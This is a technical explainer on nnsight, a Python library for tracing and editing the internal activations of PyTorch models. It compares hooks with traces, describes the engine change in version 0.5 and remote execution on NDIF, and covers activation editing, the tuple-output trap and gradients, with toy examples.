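# nnsight: how the library traces and edits the internals of PyTorch models

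## What nnsight does and what a simple trace looks like

nnsight is an open-source Python library for reading and changing the values inside a neural network while the network runs. It works with any model built in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) team at Northeastern University develops the library, chiefly for interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. The user writes ordinary Python inside a `with` block, and nnsight carries out that code in between the model's own steps.

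### Modules, activations and hooks

A PyTorch model consists of modules, which take inputs, return outputs and can contain other modules. A language model, for example, contains a stack of layers, and each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Running the model once from input to output is called a forward pass, and the values the modules compute along the way are called activations. In GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each layer outputs 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a ten-token prompt produces 7,680 numbers per layer. Someone running the model normally sees only its final output, the logits, which consist of one score for each token that could come next.

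Interpretability researchers read activations to find out what information a layer carries. Reading alone cannot show whether the model uses that information, since a pattern may be present in the activations without affecting the output. So researchers also overwrite activations and check whether the model's predictions change. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the library, also describes experiments that collect gradients, edit a model's parameters or train small auxiliary models. It notes that all of these experiments, including reading and overwriting activations, require the researcher's code to run between the network's computational steps.

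David Bau, the paper's last author, gave an early example in *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum. A researcher suspected that a few neurons (single values inside an MLP) played a special role in Meta's Llama 2 7B. The test used three short prompts, each asking about one word ("cheap", "big" or "fast") and leaving the answer blank. Each prompt appeared twice in the batch. The code set the chosen neurons to 5.0 in the second copy only, leaving the first as a control, and then listed the most likely next tokens for both. The post mentions eight neurons, but its code lists ten, spread over layers 12 to 16.

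PyTorch's built-in tool for reading and editing a model's internals is the hook, a function that PyTorch calls when a chosen module runs. A forward hook runs after the module and can read or replace its output. A forward pre-hook runs just before the module and can read or replace its input.

### One intervention, written twice

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare the two styles. Both versions load Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, give it the prompt "The truth is the", and set three neurons in layer 16 to 10. (Python counts from zero, so this is the seventeenth layer.) Both target the module `layers[16].mlp.down_proj`, which is the last step of that layer's MLP and converts the neurons' activations back to the width of the layer's output. The three neurons are at indices 394, 5490 and 8929 of the module's input.

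With `mlp` standing for that module and `neurons` for the three indices, the hook version takes six lines. Some variable names differ here from the paper's:

```python
def set_neurons(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10
handle = mlp.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
tokens = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")
out = lm(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The first line defines the function that PyTorch will call, with the module and a tuple of its inputs as arguments. The second sets the three neurons to 10 in the first of those inputs, at the last token (`-1`) of every prompt in the batch (`:`). Line three attaches the function to the module, line four turns the prompt into token numbers, line five runs the model, and line six detaches the hook. Without line six, PyTorch would keep calling the function and make the same change in every later run of the model.

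The nnsight version takes three:

```python
with lm.trace(prompt):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The first line supplies the prompt and opens a trace, the block whose code nnsight runs during the forward pass. The second makes the intervention, using the same indexing as before. The third marks the whole model's output for use after the block. (The paper's code also passes `remote=True`, which sends the job to NDIF's servers.) Both versions then pick the highest-scoring next token and decode it into text. With the three neurons forced on, the model produces the opposite meaning, for instance "lie" instead of "truth".

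Comparing six lines with three somewhat overstates what the trace contributes, because one of the six is tokenisation, which nnsight's language-model wrapper handles with or without a trace. The trace saves more work when an experiment accesses many points in the model. With hooks, each point needs its own function, and the researcher has to save any value they want to keep to a variable outside that function. In a trace, the inputs and outputs of all modules are available in one block, and an intervention on one module can directly use a value from an earlier one. Changes made in a trace end with the block, and a lasting change requires a separate command, `edit`.

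Users no longer have to write PyTorch hooks, but nnsight still uses them to pass the model's values to the user's code, according to NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2 on PyPI, the Python package index.

Shortly before Bau's post, Google DeepMind had released Penzai, a library with a similar purpose for JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch. The *Penzai* documentation describes models as "legible, functional pytree data structures". A pytree is a nested container that JAX can walk through, and "functional" means that an edit creates a new model and leaves the old one unchanged. Bau wrote that the nnsight team had considered a similar style but chose Python's context managers, the objects behind `with` blocks. The team found them easier to use, since complicated customisations stay readable and remain ordinary PyTorch code. It also wanted remote execution at the core of the design. The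 claim about ease of use is the developers' own judgement. The post contains a worked nnsight example but no Penzai version of it, and the paper's side-by-side example compares nnsight with hooks.

### The wrapper and its Envoys

The user makes a model traceable by wrapping it with `model = NNsight(net)`. nnsight then builds a tree of Envoys that mirrors the tree of modules, so each Envoy has the same path as its module. An Envoy is a wrapper around one module, with attributes such as `.input` and `.output`. Printing a wrapped GPT-2 shows a `transformer` and an `lm_head`, which computes the logits. The `transformer` holds a list `h` of twelve blocks, each with an `attn` and an `mlp`. The MLP of the sixth block is therefore `model.transformer.h[5].mlp`, and its activations are `model.transformer.h[5].mlp.output`.

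NNsight can also wrap models that aren't language models. An example in its README for version 0.8.4 wraps a toy network of two linear layers, which turns five numbers into ten and those ten into two. Inside a trace on random input, the example sets the first layer's output to zero and saves the final result. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector, the bias. With zero as its input, the second layer outputs only its bias, so a reader can confirm the edit by checking that the saved result equals that bias, whatever the random input was.

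### Why values need `.save()`

Variables assigned inside a trace are generally not available after it ends. To keep a value, the user calls `.save()` on it or passes it to `nnsight.save()`. The README for 0.8.4 documents both forms and uses `.save()` in its opening example. The example zeroes the output of GPT-2's first block and saves the output of the seventh. After the trace ends, it prints the saved tensor's shape, which corresponds to one prompt of ten tokens with 768 numbers per token.

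Users also needed `.save()` before version 0.5, but for a different reason. Values inside a trace were then stand-ins for results that did not exist yet, and `.save()` made the real tensor available to the main program. The user often had to fetch it through `.value`, as Bau's example does. The developers replaced the engine in 0.5, and code in a trace now handles real tensors. nnsight discards these at the end of the block to free memory unless the user has called `.save()` on them.

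NNsight's *llms.md*, a guide for AI coding agents from around version 0.6, recommends the save function over the `.save()` method. The method depends on a small C extension that attaches `.save()` to every Python object, but an object that already has a `.save()` runs its own instead. Attaching the method also takes some time. Version 0.5.13 added a setting, `PYMOUNT`, that can disable the method and leave only the function.

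### Models without weights

Large models take a while to load, and much of the preparation for an experiment does not need the weights. By default, nnsight's language-model wrapper therefore first creates the model on PyTorch's "meta" device, where tensors have a shape and a data type but no contents. The user can print the module tree of Llama-3.1-8B and write paths to its modules without having memory for the weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

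Loading the real weights is called dispatching. With `dispatch=True`, it happens when the user creates the model. Otherwise, it happens at the first local trace. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) describes this as existing `LanguageModel` behaviour in the notes for version 0.5.14, which extends it to another class. For remote work, the local copy can stay on "meta" because the weights are on the server. The 0.8.4 README sets `dispatch=True` in its local example but not in its remote one. A network that the user loads before wrapping it with `NNsight` already has its weights.

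### Which class to use

`NNsight` accepts any PyTorch module and adds nothing specific to language, so the user has to prepare the inputs. When NDIF demonstrated it on Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images as well as text, the example code had to load the matching processor, format the conversation and convert it to token numbers before tracing.

`LanguageModel` does that preparation for text models from Hugging Face, the company whose `transformers` library and website distribute most open language models. Given a model's name, it loads the model and its tokenizer, so traces can take plain strings as input. It passes other arguments, such as numerical precision or the placement of layers on several GPUs, to Hugging Face's loading function. If a user passes in a model that is already loaded, they must also pass in its tokenizer, or nnsight raises an error. The class dates from the project's early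 releases, and both the 2024 paper and the documentation for version 0.6.2 use it.

The 0.8.4 README uses `TransformersModel` instead of `LanguageModel`. The new class takes a Hugging Face name in the same way and accepts `dispatch=True`, and its traces look the same. The documentation switched after 0.6.2. The README does not mention `LanguageModel`, explain the change or confirm that older scripts still run, so the `LanguageModel` import is worth testing before using the paper's code in a current installation. nnsight also has separate wrappers for vLLM, a fast inference engine, and diffusers, Hugging Face's library of image generators.

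### Module names and nnterp

nnsight keeps the names that each model's programmers chose, and these differ. As Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, points out, the layers of GPT-2 are at `model.transformer.h` and those of Llama at `model.model.layers`, so code for one fails on the other. This is the price of running the original Hugging Face implementation. TransformerLens, an older interpretability library, made the opposite choice. It reimplements each architecture under uniform names, which means manual work for every new architecture and can introduce small numerical differences from the original.

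nnsight's own remedy is the `rename` argument, a dictionary from old names to new ones. With `rename={"transformer.h": "layers"}`, the path `model.layers[0]` works on GPT-2, and the original path works as well. nnterp, Dumas's add-on, supplies such dictionaries ready-made. Its class `StandardizedTransformer` gives every supported model the same names (`embed_tokens`, `layers`, `self_attn`, `mlp`, `ln_final`, `lm_head`) and covers more than 50 model variants.

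Output formats cause trouble as well as names. Since version 4.54 of `transformers`, the layers of Qwen and Llama models have returned a single tensor instead of a tuple with the tensor in first place. Older experiments extracted the tensor with `output[0]`, which on a bare tensor selects the first prompt of the batch without raising an error. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. nnterp's accessor `layers_output[i]` returns the tensor in either case. Whenever nnterp loads a model, it also tests, among other things, whether outputs have the expected shapes and whether interventions change the result. Dumas says these tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day, but he describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtler faults.

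### Origin and releases

The project began in 2023. Its developers wanted researchers to be able to study models too large for their own machines. To show the need, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although much stronger open models were available. They suggest that engineering and hardware barriers explain part of this. Researchers may also prefer small models because they are quicker to experiment on, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. The US National Science Foundation later funded a service built on nnsight, which became NDIF, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

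NNsight's *Changelog* (2024) dates version 0.3.0 to 29 August 2024. That release added sessions and model editing, and changed `.input` to give only a module's first input instead of all of them. Bau's example predates this change, and the paper's three-line trace came after it. Versions 0.4 and 0.5 came out over the next thirteen months, since NDIF had reached 0.5.6 by 29 September 2025. The last 0.5 release that NDIF lists is 0.5.15, from 13 January 2026. Version 0.6 was out by 28 February, when circuit-tracer, a tool built on nnsight, moved to 0.6.1. DepScope, a package index, dates 0.6.3 to 20 March 2026 and still showed it as the newest version on 30 April, so 0.7 came out after that. Version 0.8.4 reached PyPI on 23 November 2026.

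## How nnsight runs the code in a trace

A trace refers to values that the model has not yet computed when Python reaches the block. Up to version 0.4, nnsight dealt with this by recording the user's operations and carrying them out later, during the forward pass. Since version 0.5, it runs the user's own code alongside the model and pauses that code wherever it needs a value. The toy network from the 0.8.4 README is small enough to follow through both engines:

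```python
first = torch.nn.Linear(5, 10)
second = torch.nn.Linear(10, 2)
model = NNsight(torch.nn.Sequential(first, second))
x = torch.rand(1, 5)
with model.trace(x):
    model[0].output[:] = 0
    out = model.output.save()
```

The first layer computes h = W₁x + b₁ and the second computes y = W₂h + b₂, so with h at zero, `out` must equal the bias b₂. This also tests whether nnsight makes the edit before the second layer runs, because if it made the edit afterward, `out` would still depend on the random input.

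### Up to version 0.4: recording a graph

In the old engine, `model[0].output` returned a stand-in called a Proxy. Each Proxy had a Node, which recorded one operation and its arguments. The Proxy class replaced the special methods that Python and PyTorch call for indexing, arithmetic and so on, so using a Proxy added a Node to the intervention graph and returned another Proxy without computing anything. In the code comments of *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, Bau calls the tensors inside the block "virtual" and says they define a computation plan.

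Python ran the lines of the block immediately, but only to build this plan. The first line of the toy trace created a Node for the layer's output. It also created one for the slice and one for the assignment, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who describe a nearly identical line. The second line added a Node for the network's output and another for the save.

At the end of the block, nnsight attached hooks to the modules whose inputs or outputs the trace had used, here the first layer and the whole network. Then it started the model. When the first layer finished, its hook put the real h into the matching Node and ran the Nodes that depended on it, stopping at the next Node that stood for a module's input or output. By then h was all zeros, so the second layer computed its result from zeros. The hook on the whole network did the same for y, and then nnsight removed both hooks. If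 a model called a module several times, the module's part of the graph could run again on each call.

### The paper's formalism

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write the model as a computation graph C = (V, A, E). V contains the values, A the operations applied to them, and E the edges that link values to operations. The user's code forms a second graph, with values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of edges join the graphs:

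- A getter runs from V to A′, so an operation of the user's reads a value from the model.
- A setter runs from V′ to A, so an operation of the model receives a value from the user's code.

The combined graph must stay acyclic, meaning no path may lead back to its starting point, because a cycle would leave no order in which to compute the values.

For the toy trace, with h′ as the zeroed version of h, the combined graph is a single chain:

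x → layer 1 → h → set to zero → h′ → layer 2 → y → save

The edge from h to "set to zero" is a getter, the edge from h′ to layer 2 is a setter, and the edge from y to "save" is another getter. If the user wanted to compute h′ from y, the path would run from y to h′ and through layer 2 back to y, so layer 2 would need its own output before it could run. That experiment takes two forward passes, one to read y and another to use it.

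### Freeing values and checking shapes

nnsight also used the graph to decide when to discard a value. A Node that used another Node's result counted as a listener of that Node. Once a Node had no listeners left to run, nnsight cleared its value, which freed memory before the forward pass ended. Calling `.save()` added a `LockProtocol` listener, which did nothing and never counted as finished, so nnsight kept the saved value after the block ended.

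The old engine recorded operations without any numbers, so a wrong index could go unnoticed until the model ran. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe two optional checks that find such mistakes earlier. Both use PyTorch's fake tensors, which have a shape, a data type and a device but use no memory for contents. Scanning passes fake tensors through the model and stores the resulting shapes on the Envoys. Validation then runs each intervention on the fake tensors as the user adds it. In the toy network, the first layer's output has shape [1, 10], so the last valid index in the second dimension is 9. The line `model[0].output[:, 12] = 0` would therefore fail validation before the real forward pass.

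Scanning outlasted the old engine. In current versions, `model.scan(...)` opens a block that works like a trace but uses fake tensors. The *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, which is the `llms.md` file and covers versions from 0.5 on, uses it to look up the width of GPT-2's layers:

```python
with model.scan("Hello"):
    dim = nnsight.save(model.transformer.h[0].output[0].shape[-1])
```

The result is 768. Even an integer needs the save function, because a scan discards unsaved values just as a trace does. Fake tensors have no contents, so a scan can catch an out-of-range index but cannot show whether an intervention produces sensible numbers.

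### Since version 0.5: running the user's code

The new engine compiles the block's code into a function instead of using Proxies and recording a graph. According to the README for version 0.6.2, nnsight captures the code on entering the block and leaves before any of it has run. It parses the source into a syntax tree, a structured form of the code, and compiles it into the function. This function runs in a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program, while the model runs in the main thread.

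The toy trace then goes as follows:

1. The worker thread starts on the first line and reaches `model[0].output`. It requests that value and stops.
2. The main thread runs the first layer. A hook on the layer passes the real tensor h to the worker thread, and the main thread now waits.
3. The worker thread sets the ten numbers to zero. It moves on to the second line, reaches `model.output`, requests it and stops again.
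4. The main thread continues with the second layer, which receives the zeros and returns its bias. When the network finishes, a hook delivers y.
5. The worker thread marks y to be kept and ends. The main thread finishes the trace, and `out` contains an ordinary tensor.

The worker thread requests a value by specifying the module's path, whether to return its input or output, and a counter for how many times the module has run. The main thread delivers the value and waits until the worker thread makes another request or ends. If the user assigns a new tensor to `.output`, the worker thread sends it to the main thread, and nnsight uses it in place of the module's own output. The toy trace doesn't need this, because `[:] = 0` changes the tensor that the model is already using.

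Only one thread runs at a time, so the two cannot change the same tensor at once, and the second thread does not speed anything up. nnsight uses it to pause the user's code partway through a line and resume it later with all its variables intact.

To capture a trace's source code, nnsight has to be able to find it, and it does this with Python's `inspect` module, which normally reads the text from a file. The guide warns of problems with functions created dynamically or passed to Python as a string on the command line. To avoid repeating the work, nnsight caches each trace's source and compiled code by file name, line number, function name and type of trace. NDIF introduced this caching as an optional setting in version 0.5.13, and by the time of the guide it was always on.

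### Error messages

The code runs in a compiled function in another thread, so a normal Python error message would point to places in nnsight that the user has never seen. nnsight catches the error at the edge of the trace, converts the line numbers to match the user's file and rebuilds the message. The guide's example asks for `model.transformer.h[100]` in GPT-2, which has twelve layers. The user sees an `IndexError` with the name of their script and the line with the mistake.

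The error also keeps its type, so a `try` statement around the trace can catch an `IndexError`. By default, nnsight hides its own part of the message. Setting `CONFIG.APP.DEBUG = True` shows it, which helps when the bug may be in nnsight. Calling Python's `breakpoint()` inside a trace opens the debugger at that line, with the real tensors available to inspect.

### Conditions, loops and printing

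With real tensors in the block, ordinary Python can depend on what the model computes. This version of the toy trace zeroes the first layer only if its average output is positive:

```python
with model.trace(x):
    h = model[0].output
    if h.mean() > 0:
        h[:] = 0
    out = model.output.save()
```

In the old engine, Python reached the `if` before h had a value, so it couldn't compare h with zero. The user had to write the condition with `nnsight.cond()`, which put it into the graph. For the same reason, `print(h)` showed a description of the Proxy, and the user needed nnsight's `log` function to see the value during the run. Now `print(h.mean())` prints the mean.

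Loops had partly worked. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' code for attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate what each component contributes, has an ordinary `for` loop inside the trace that goes through a list of modules. This worked because the list existed before the model ran, and each round of the loop added more Nodes. To train an add-on for a model over many batches, the same paper's code uses `session.iter`, which recorded the loop itself as part of the graph.

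The guide's version notes list what the new engine replaced but give no further argument for the change. Ordinary `if` and `for` statements replaced `nnsight.cond()` and `session.iter()`. The team also deprecated `nnsight.apply()`, `nnsight.local()` and special versions of Python's lists and dictionaries. The list suggests that the team made the change because the old design required developers to supply a substitute for each part of Python that needed a real value, and users to learn them all. The README for version 0.8.4 says users can write ordinary Python on an internal value "as if you already had it".

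The switch also had disadvantages. In the first version of their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues counted the graph among the library's strengths. It let nnsight remove Nodes whose results nobody used, and they expected further savings from combining or replacing operations. Users could inspect the graph, draw it, or export it as a file for others to run. An engine that runs the code as written has no graph to optimise or export, although a short Python script is easy to share.

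### The forward-order rule

The new engine is stricter about the order of lines. Within one trace on a single input, the code must access modules in the order in which the model runs them. Swapping the two lines of the toy trace breaks it:

```python
with model.trace(x):
    out = model.output.save()
    model[0].output[:] = 0
```

The worker thread waits at the first line until the whole network has finished. When it reaches the second line and requests the first layer's output, that layer has already run and will not run again, so nnsight raises an `OutOfOrderError`. The error message contains the phrase "was missed" and the value's name, for instance `model.layer.output.i0`, where `i0` stands for the module's first run.

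Going by the paper's description, the old engine should have accepted the swapped version. Each hook ran the Nodes belonging to its own module, so the edit would have happened at the first layer wherever its line appeared in the block. The swapped trace's graph is also the same chain as before, so it has no cycle. Any trace that keeps to forward order satisfies the acyclicity rule, because code that has waited for a late value can no longer change an earlier one. But a trace can be acyclic without keeping to forward order, so some valid traces from version 0.4 fail in 0.5 until the user reorders their lines.

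Documents from around version 0.6 are inconsistent about what happens when a user breaks the ordering rule. The 0.6.2 README and the guide both warn of a "deadlock", in which the program would hang because each thread is waiting for the other. But both also list `OutOfOrderError` as a common error, so users of these versions should expect an error message rather than a frozen program. If the model finishes without running the requested module, the user gets a `ValueError` beginning "Execution complete but", and the guide advises checking the module's path. A user who needs values out of order can put the second request in a separate invoke, which has its own worker thread.

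### Sending a trace to a shared server

The change of engine also affects what nnsight sends to NDIF, where researchers share large models that are already loaded. Up to version 0.4, nnsight sent only the recorded operations, by converting the intervention graph to JSON, a text format for structured data. One of the paper's examples trains a LoRA, a pair of small matrices added to a layer. According to the example's comments, the Python object defining the LoRA stays on the user's computer. The server creates the matrices and returns them after training.

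On the server, the graph also had to work with models split across several GPUs, where each GPU might hold only part of a tensor. NDIF recorded how it had split the tensor, gathered the parts, ran the user's operations on the full tensor, and split the result again. Users could therefore write `output[:] = 0` without knowing how the model was split.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that the graph made sharing safer. They compare NDIF with Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic in which researchers attach hooks containing arbitrary code. Sharing one copy of a model between users is unsafe under those conditions, they write, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy, which is expensive. NDIF could let users take turns on the same copy. The paper names three safeguards:

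- Interventions do not permanently change the model's own computation graph.
- Users work with a copy of the parameters and cannot access the originals.
- Users need the model provider's permission, which Hugging Face checks when nnsight downloads the model's description.

The third safeguard controls who may use a model but not what they run. The first two protect the shared copy as long as a user's job can do only what the graph allows. JSON helps with this because it is data, so a server can read every operation in the list before running any and refuse those it does not recognise. The paper's list of safeguards doesn't include such a check, so how much protection the format gave in practice depends on how NDIF processed it.

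Since version 0.5, nnsight has sent the user's Python code itself, because there is no longer a graph to send. The code is serialised so that another computer can rebuild and run it. A `print` inside a remote trace therefore runs on the server, and NDIF sends the text back as a log message. If the user creates a list before the block and appends to it inside, the list on their own computer stays empty because the server worked on a copy. The guide tells users to create the list inside the trace and save it.

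This is much closer to the arbitrary code that the paper objected to in Garçon, and the paper's argument for the graph does not apply to it. Without restrictions on the server, such code could overwrite a shared model's weights, changing the next user's results, or read files unrelated to the experiment. NDIF may well have such restrictions. The guide describes a remote job from the API key check through the queue to the finished result, but it mentions no sandbox (a closed-off environment for untrusted code) and no list of permitted operations.

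*eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart to NDIF, built on the same architecture, that runs its models in Docker containers and processes requests in the order they arrive. A container limits what a program can reach on the rest of the machine, but it does not by itself protect a model from other code running in the same container. NDIF may run its own servers differently. Its server code is public, so an institution that wants to host its own copy can inspect the isolation before giving outside users access.

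## Reading, changing and differentiating activations

### Inputs and outputs

Inside a trace, the user reads a module's values through three attributes of its Envoy. `.output` is what the module returned. `.inputs` is a pair containing a tuple of the module's positional arguments and a dictionary of its keyword arguments. `.input` is the first positional argument, which in a language model is usually the tensor of activations.

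The attributes have had these meanings since version 0.3.0. Before that, `.input` was the whole pair, so getting the tensor took `module.input[0][0]`. The changelog lists this as a breaking change, but old code can still run and give wrong results. The LoRA example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues still contains `self.module.input[0][0]`. With the current `.input`, those indices select the vector for the first token of the first prompt. The example's matrix multiplications accept that vector, and PyTorch adds the result to every token of every prompt without raising an error.

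To record many modules at once, the user calls `tracer.cache()`:

```python
with model.trace(prompt) as tracer:
    cache = tracer.cache(modules=[model.transformer.h[0], model.lm_head])
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0
```

After the trace, `cache['model.transformer.h.0'].output` is the first block's output, and `cache.model.transformer.h[0].output` gives the same tensor. According to the *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, the call has to come before any interventions. The cache then contains the edited values, so the block's output here is all zeros. Adding `include_inputs=True` stores the inputs too. Without a list of modules, the cache covers every module in the model, including those inside each block, so a list saves a lot of memory on a large model.

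### Reading inside a module with `.source`

Hooks on modules cannot reach values that never appear as a module's input or output. For example, an attention module calculates how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, but these attention weights may exist only as a variable inside its `forward` method, which performs the module's computation.

`.source` can. When the user accesses it, nnsight rewrites the module's `forward` method so that every function call inside it has its own access point. Printing `model.transformer.h[0].attn.source` shows the method's code with a name beside each call. In the guide's printout for GPT-2, the attention calculation is `attention_interface_0` and the final projection is `self_c_proj_0`. Each of these has `.input`, `.inputs` and `.output`, which the user can read or change as on a module:

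```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    result = model.transformer.h[0].attn.source.attention_interface_0.output
    mixed = result[0].save()
```

The user can also go a level deeper, since `attention_interface_0` has its own `.source`, which shows the PyTorch function it calls. This works for functions but not for submodules, which the user has to access by their normal path.

The guide's example for extracting attention weights appears to use the wrong index. It takes `output[0]` of `attention_interface_0`, but in the guide's own printout the call returns `attn_output, attn_weights` in that order, so the weights should be at index 1. Some fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights, so the weights can't be read from them. nnterp, the add-on that gives models uniform module names, therefore requires the slower "eager" implementation for reading attention weights,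 and checks that each token's weights sum to 1.

The names in `.source` come from Hugging Face's code, so they can change when that code does. Dumas warns that nnterp's access to attention weights may break with a new `transformers` release, for instance if a variable is renamed. He lists four model classes for which this feature was still unfinished, including the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

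### Editing in place and replacing

There are two ways to change an activation:

```python
mlp.output[:] = 0               # in place
mlp.output = mlp.output * 0.5   # replacement
```

As in the toy trace, the first line changes the tensor the model is already using. The second gives nnsight a new tensor to pass on instead. In-place editing is convenient for changing part of a tensor, such as the last token. Replacement suits calculations that produce a whole new tensor, but the result must have the shape the next module expects. Any new tensor must also be on the same device as the activations, so a user who creates noise on the CPU has to move it with `.to(device)` before adding it to activations on a GPU.

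In-place editing can also change a value that the user saved earlier:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    out = model.transformer.h[0].mlp.output
    before = out.save()
    copy = out.clone().save()
    out[:] = 0
```

After this trace, `before` contains only zeros because `.save()` does not copy a tensor, so `before` and `out` are the same tensor. `copy` contains the original activations because `.clone()` copied them before the edit. Replacement avoids this problem because it leaves the old tensor unchanged.

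### Skipping a module

Replacing a module's output does not stop the module from running. To avoid the computation, the user calls `skip()` with a value to use as the output:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    h0 = model.transformer.h[0].output
    model.transformer.h[1].skip(h0)
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Here the third block receives the first block's output directly. Comparing `logits` with those of a normal run shows how much the second block matters for this prompt. The replacement value must have the same form as the module's real output, so a module that returns a tuple needs a tuple. The modules inside a skipped block do not run, so the trace cannot read them. Skips must follow the order of the forward pass, like any other access in a trace.

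### Edits that persist

To make an intervention last beyond one trace, the user puts it in an `edit()` block:

```python
with model.edit() as edited:
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0
```

The code in the `with` block refers to `model`, but the change applies only to `edited`. The first block outputs zeros in `edited.trace(...)` and its normal values in `model.trace(...)`. With `model.edit(inplace=True)`, the change applies to `model` itself until the user calls `model.clear_edits()`, which removes all in-place edits.

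The nnsight changelog describes edits as default interventions for every forward pass. The library therefore repeats the intervention on each run and does not alter the weights. This makes edits easy to undo, but weights saved to disk would not include them.

### Calling modules out of order: the logit lens

Inside a trace, users can also call the model's modules on values they choose. They can use this to apply the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 to see what a language model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The logit lens takes the output of a middle layer and applies the model's final normalisation (`ln_f` in GPT-2), then the `lm_head`, which computes the logits.

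```python
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    tokens = nnsight.save([])
    for block in model.transformer.h:
        logits = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(block.output))
        tokens.append(logits[0, -1].argmax(-1))
```

This loop, written for the plain-tensor outputs of version 0.8.4, collects one predicted token for each of GPT-2's twelve blocks. The last prediction should match the model's own, because the model applies the same two steps to the last block's output. The README for 0.8.4 has a shorter example that prints "Paris". The example's description mentions decoding a middle layer, but the code uses `h[-1]`, the last block, so it only reproduces the model's normal prediction.

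The calls do not break the forward-order rule, even though `lm_head` normally runs last. When code inside a trace calls a module this way, nnsight runs the module's `forward` method directly, without triggering its hooks. The model later runs `lm_head` as usual, and the trace can still read that output.

A researcher might attach a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, and want to read its `.output`. This requires the hooks, so the call needs `hook=True`. The guide's example reads that output from a second invoke.

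### The tuple trap

Many examples written for version 0.6 contain `model.transformer.h[0].output[0]`. The NNsight README for 0.6.2 explains that GPT-2's layers return tuples with the activations at index 0. The README for 0.8.4 describes a block's output as a plain tensor, so `[0]` selects the first prompt of the batch instead.

The cause is probably Hugging Face's `transformers` library, not nnsight. In both versions, nnsight's `.output` gives the user what the module returned. If nnsight had started unpacking tuples, attention outputs should have changed too, but according to the 0.8.4 README, attention still returns a tuple. Dumas also traced an earlier case of the same change, in Llama and Qwen layers, to `transformers` 4.54.

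Hugging Face's *model output tracing* describes a mechanism that may explain the change. The mechanism collects hidden states and attention weights directly from the modules that produce them, so a block no longer has to return extra values alongside its activations. It is unclear which `transformers` release changed GPT-2, so a user cannot tell from the nnsight version which form they will get. Someone who keeps nnsight at 0.6.2 but upgrades `transformers` could see the output change from a tuple to a tensor.

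Some old code fails with an error after the change, and some runs but does the wrong thing. The table shows what happens with two prompts of ten tokens each in GPT-2:

| Code | If the output is a tuple | If it is a plain tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Both prompts, shape [2, 10, 768] | First prompt only, shape [10, 768] |
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Zeroes both prompts | Zeroes the first prompt only |
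| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | Zeroes the last token of each prompt | Zeroes the last of the 768 numbers for every token of the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0` | Zeroes the last token of each prompt | Raises an `IndexError` |

With a single prompt, `output[0][:] = 0` has the same effect whether the module returns a tuple or a tensor, so a test on one prompt can pass while a later experiment on a batch gives wrong results. Running new code on an old installation is safer, because `output[:] = 0` raises an error when the output is a tuple.

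The guide gives conflicting advice on replacing the activations inside a tuple. It recommends `output[0] = new` in one place and calls it a mistake in another, on the grounds that it replaces the whole tuple. Ordinary Python tuples do not allow item assignment. The reliable way is to build a new tuple, `output = (new,) + output[1:]`, with the full path to the module before `output` on both sides.

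Since version 0.5, traces have handled real values, so the user can check which form they have:

```python
out = model.transformer.h[0].output
h = out[0] if isinstance(out, tuple) else out
h[:] = 0
```

This works with both forms, as do nnterp's accessors.

### Gradients before version 0.5

A gradient measures how much a result, often called the loss, would change if an activation increased slightly. PyTorch calculates gradients in a backward pass, which starts at the loss and goes through the model in reverse.

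In the old engine, the user requested a gradient first and started the backward pass afterwards. For the toy network, the code was:

```python
with model.trace(x):
    dh = model[0].output.grad.save()
    model.output.sum().backward()
```

`model[0].output` was a Proxy, and accessing `.grad` on it added a Node to the intervention graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that when this Node ran, it attached a backward hook to the real tensor. During the backward pass, the hook stored the gradient in the Node, and the user's code could treat it like any other value.

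This order cannot work in the new engine, which runs the lines in the order they are written. When the first line runs, the backward pass has not happened yet, so the real tensor has no gradient to save.

### Gradients since version 0.5

The backward pass now has its own `with` block:

```python
with model.trace(x):
    h = model[0].output
    y = model.output
    with y.sum().backward():
        dy = y.grad.save()
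        dh = h.grad.save()
```

When the user imports nnsight, it replaces PyTorch's `backward` method with one that checks whether the call opens a block. If it does, nnsight runs the block's code during the backward pass, just as a trace runs during the forward pass. Only gradients are available inside the block, and they belong to tensors, not modules, so the user has to read `h` and `y` before the block. Requesting an `.output` inside it raises an error. The forward trace continues once the block ends.

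The toy network makes it possible to check the result by hand. Its second layer computes y = W₂h + b₂, where h has ten numbers and y has two. The loss is L = y₁ + y₂. Increasing the hidden number hⱼ by a small amount changes y₁ by W₂[1, j] times that amount and y₂ by W₂[2, j] times that amount, so

∂L/∂hⱼ = W₂[1, j] + W₂[2, j]

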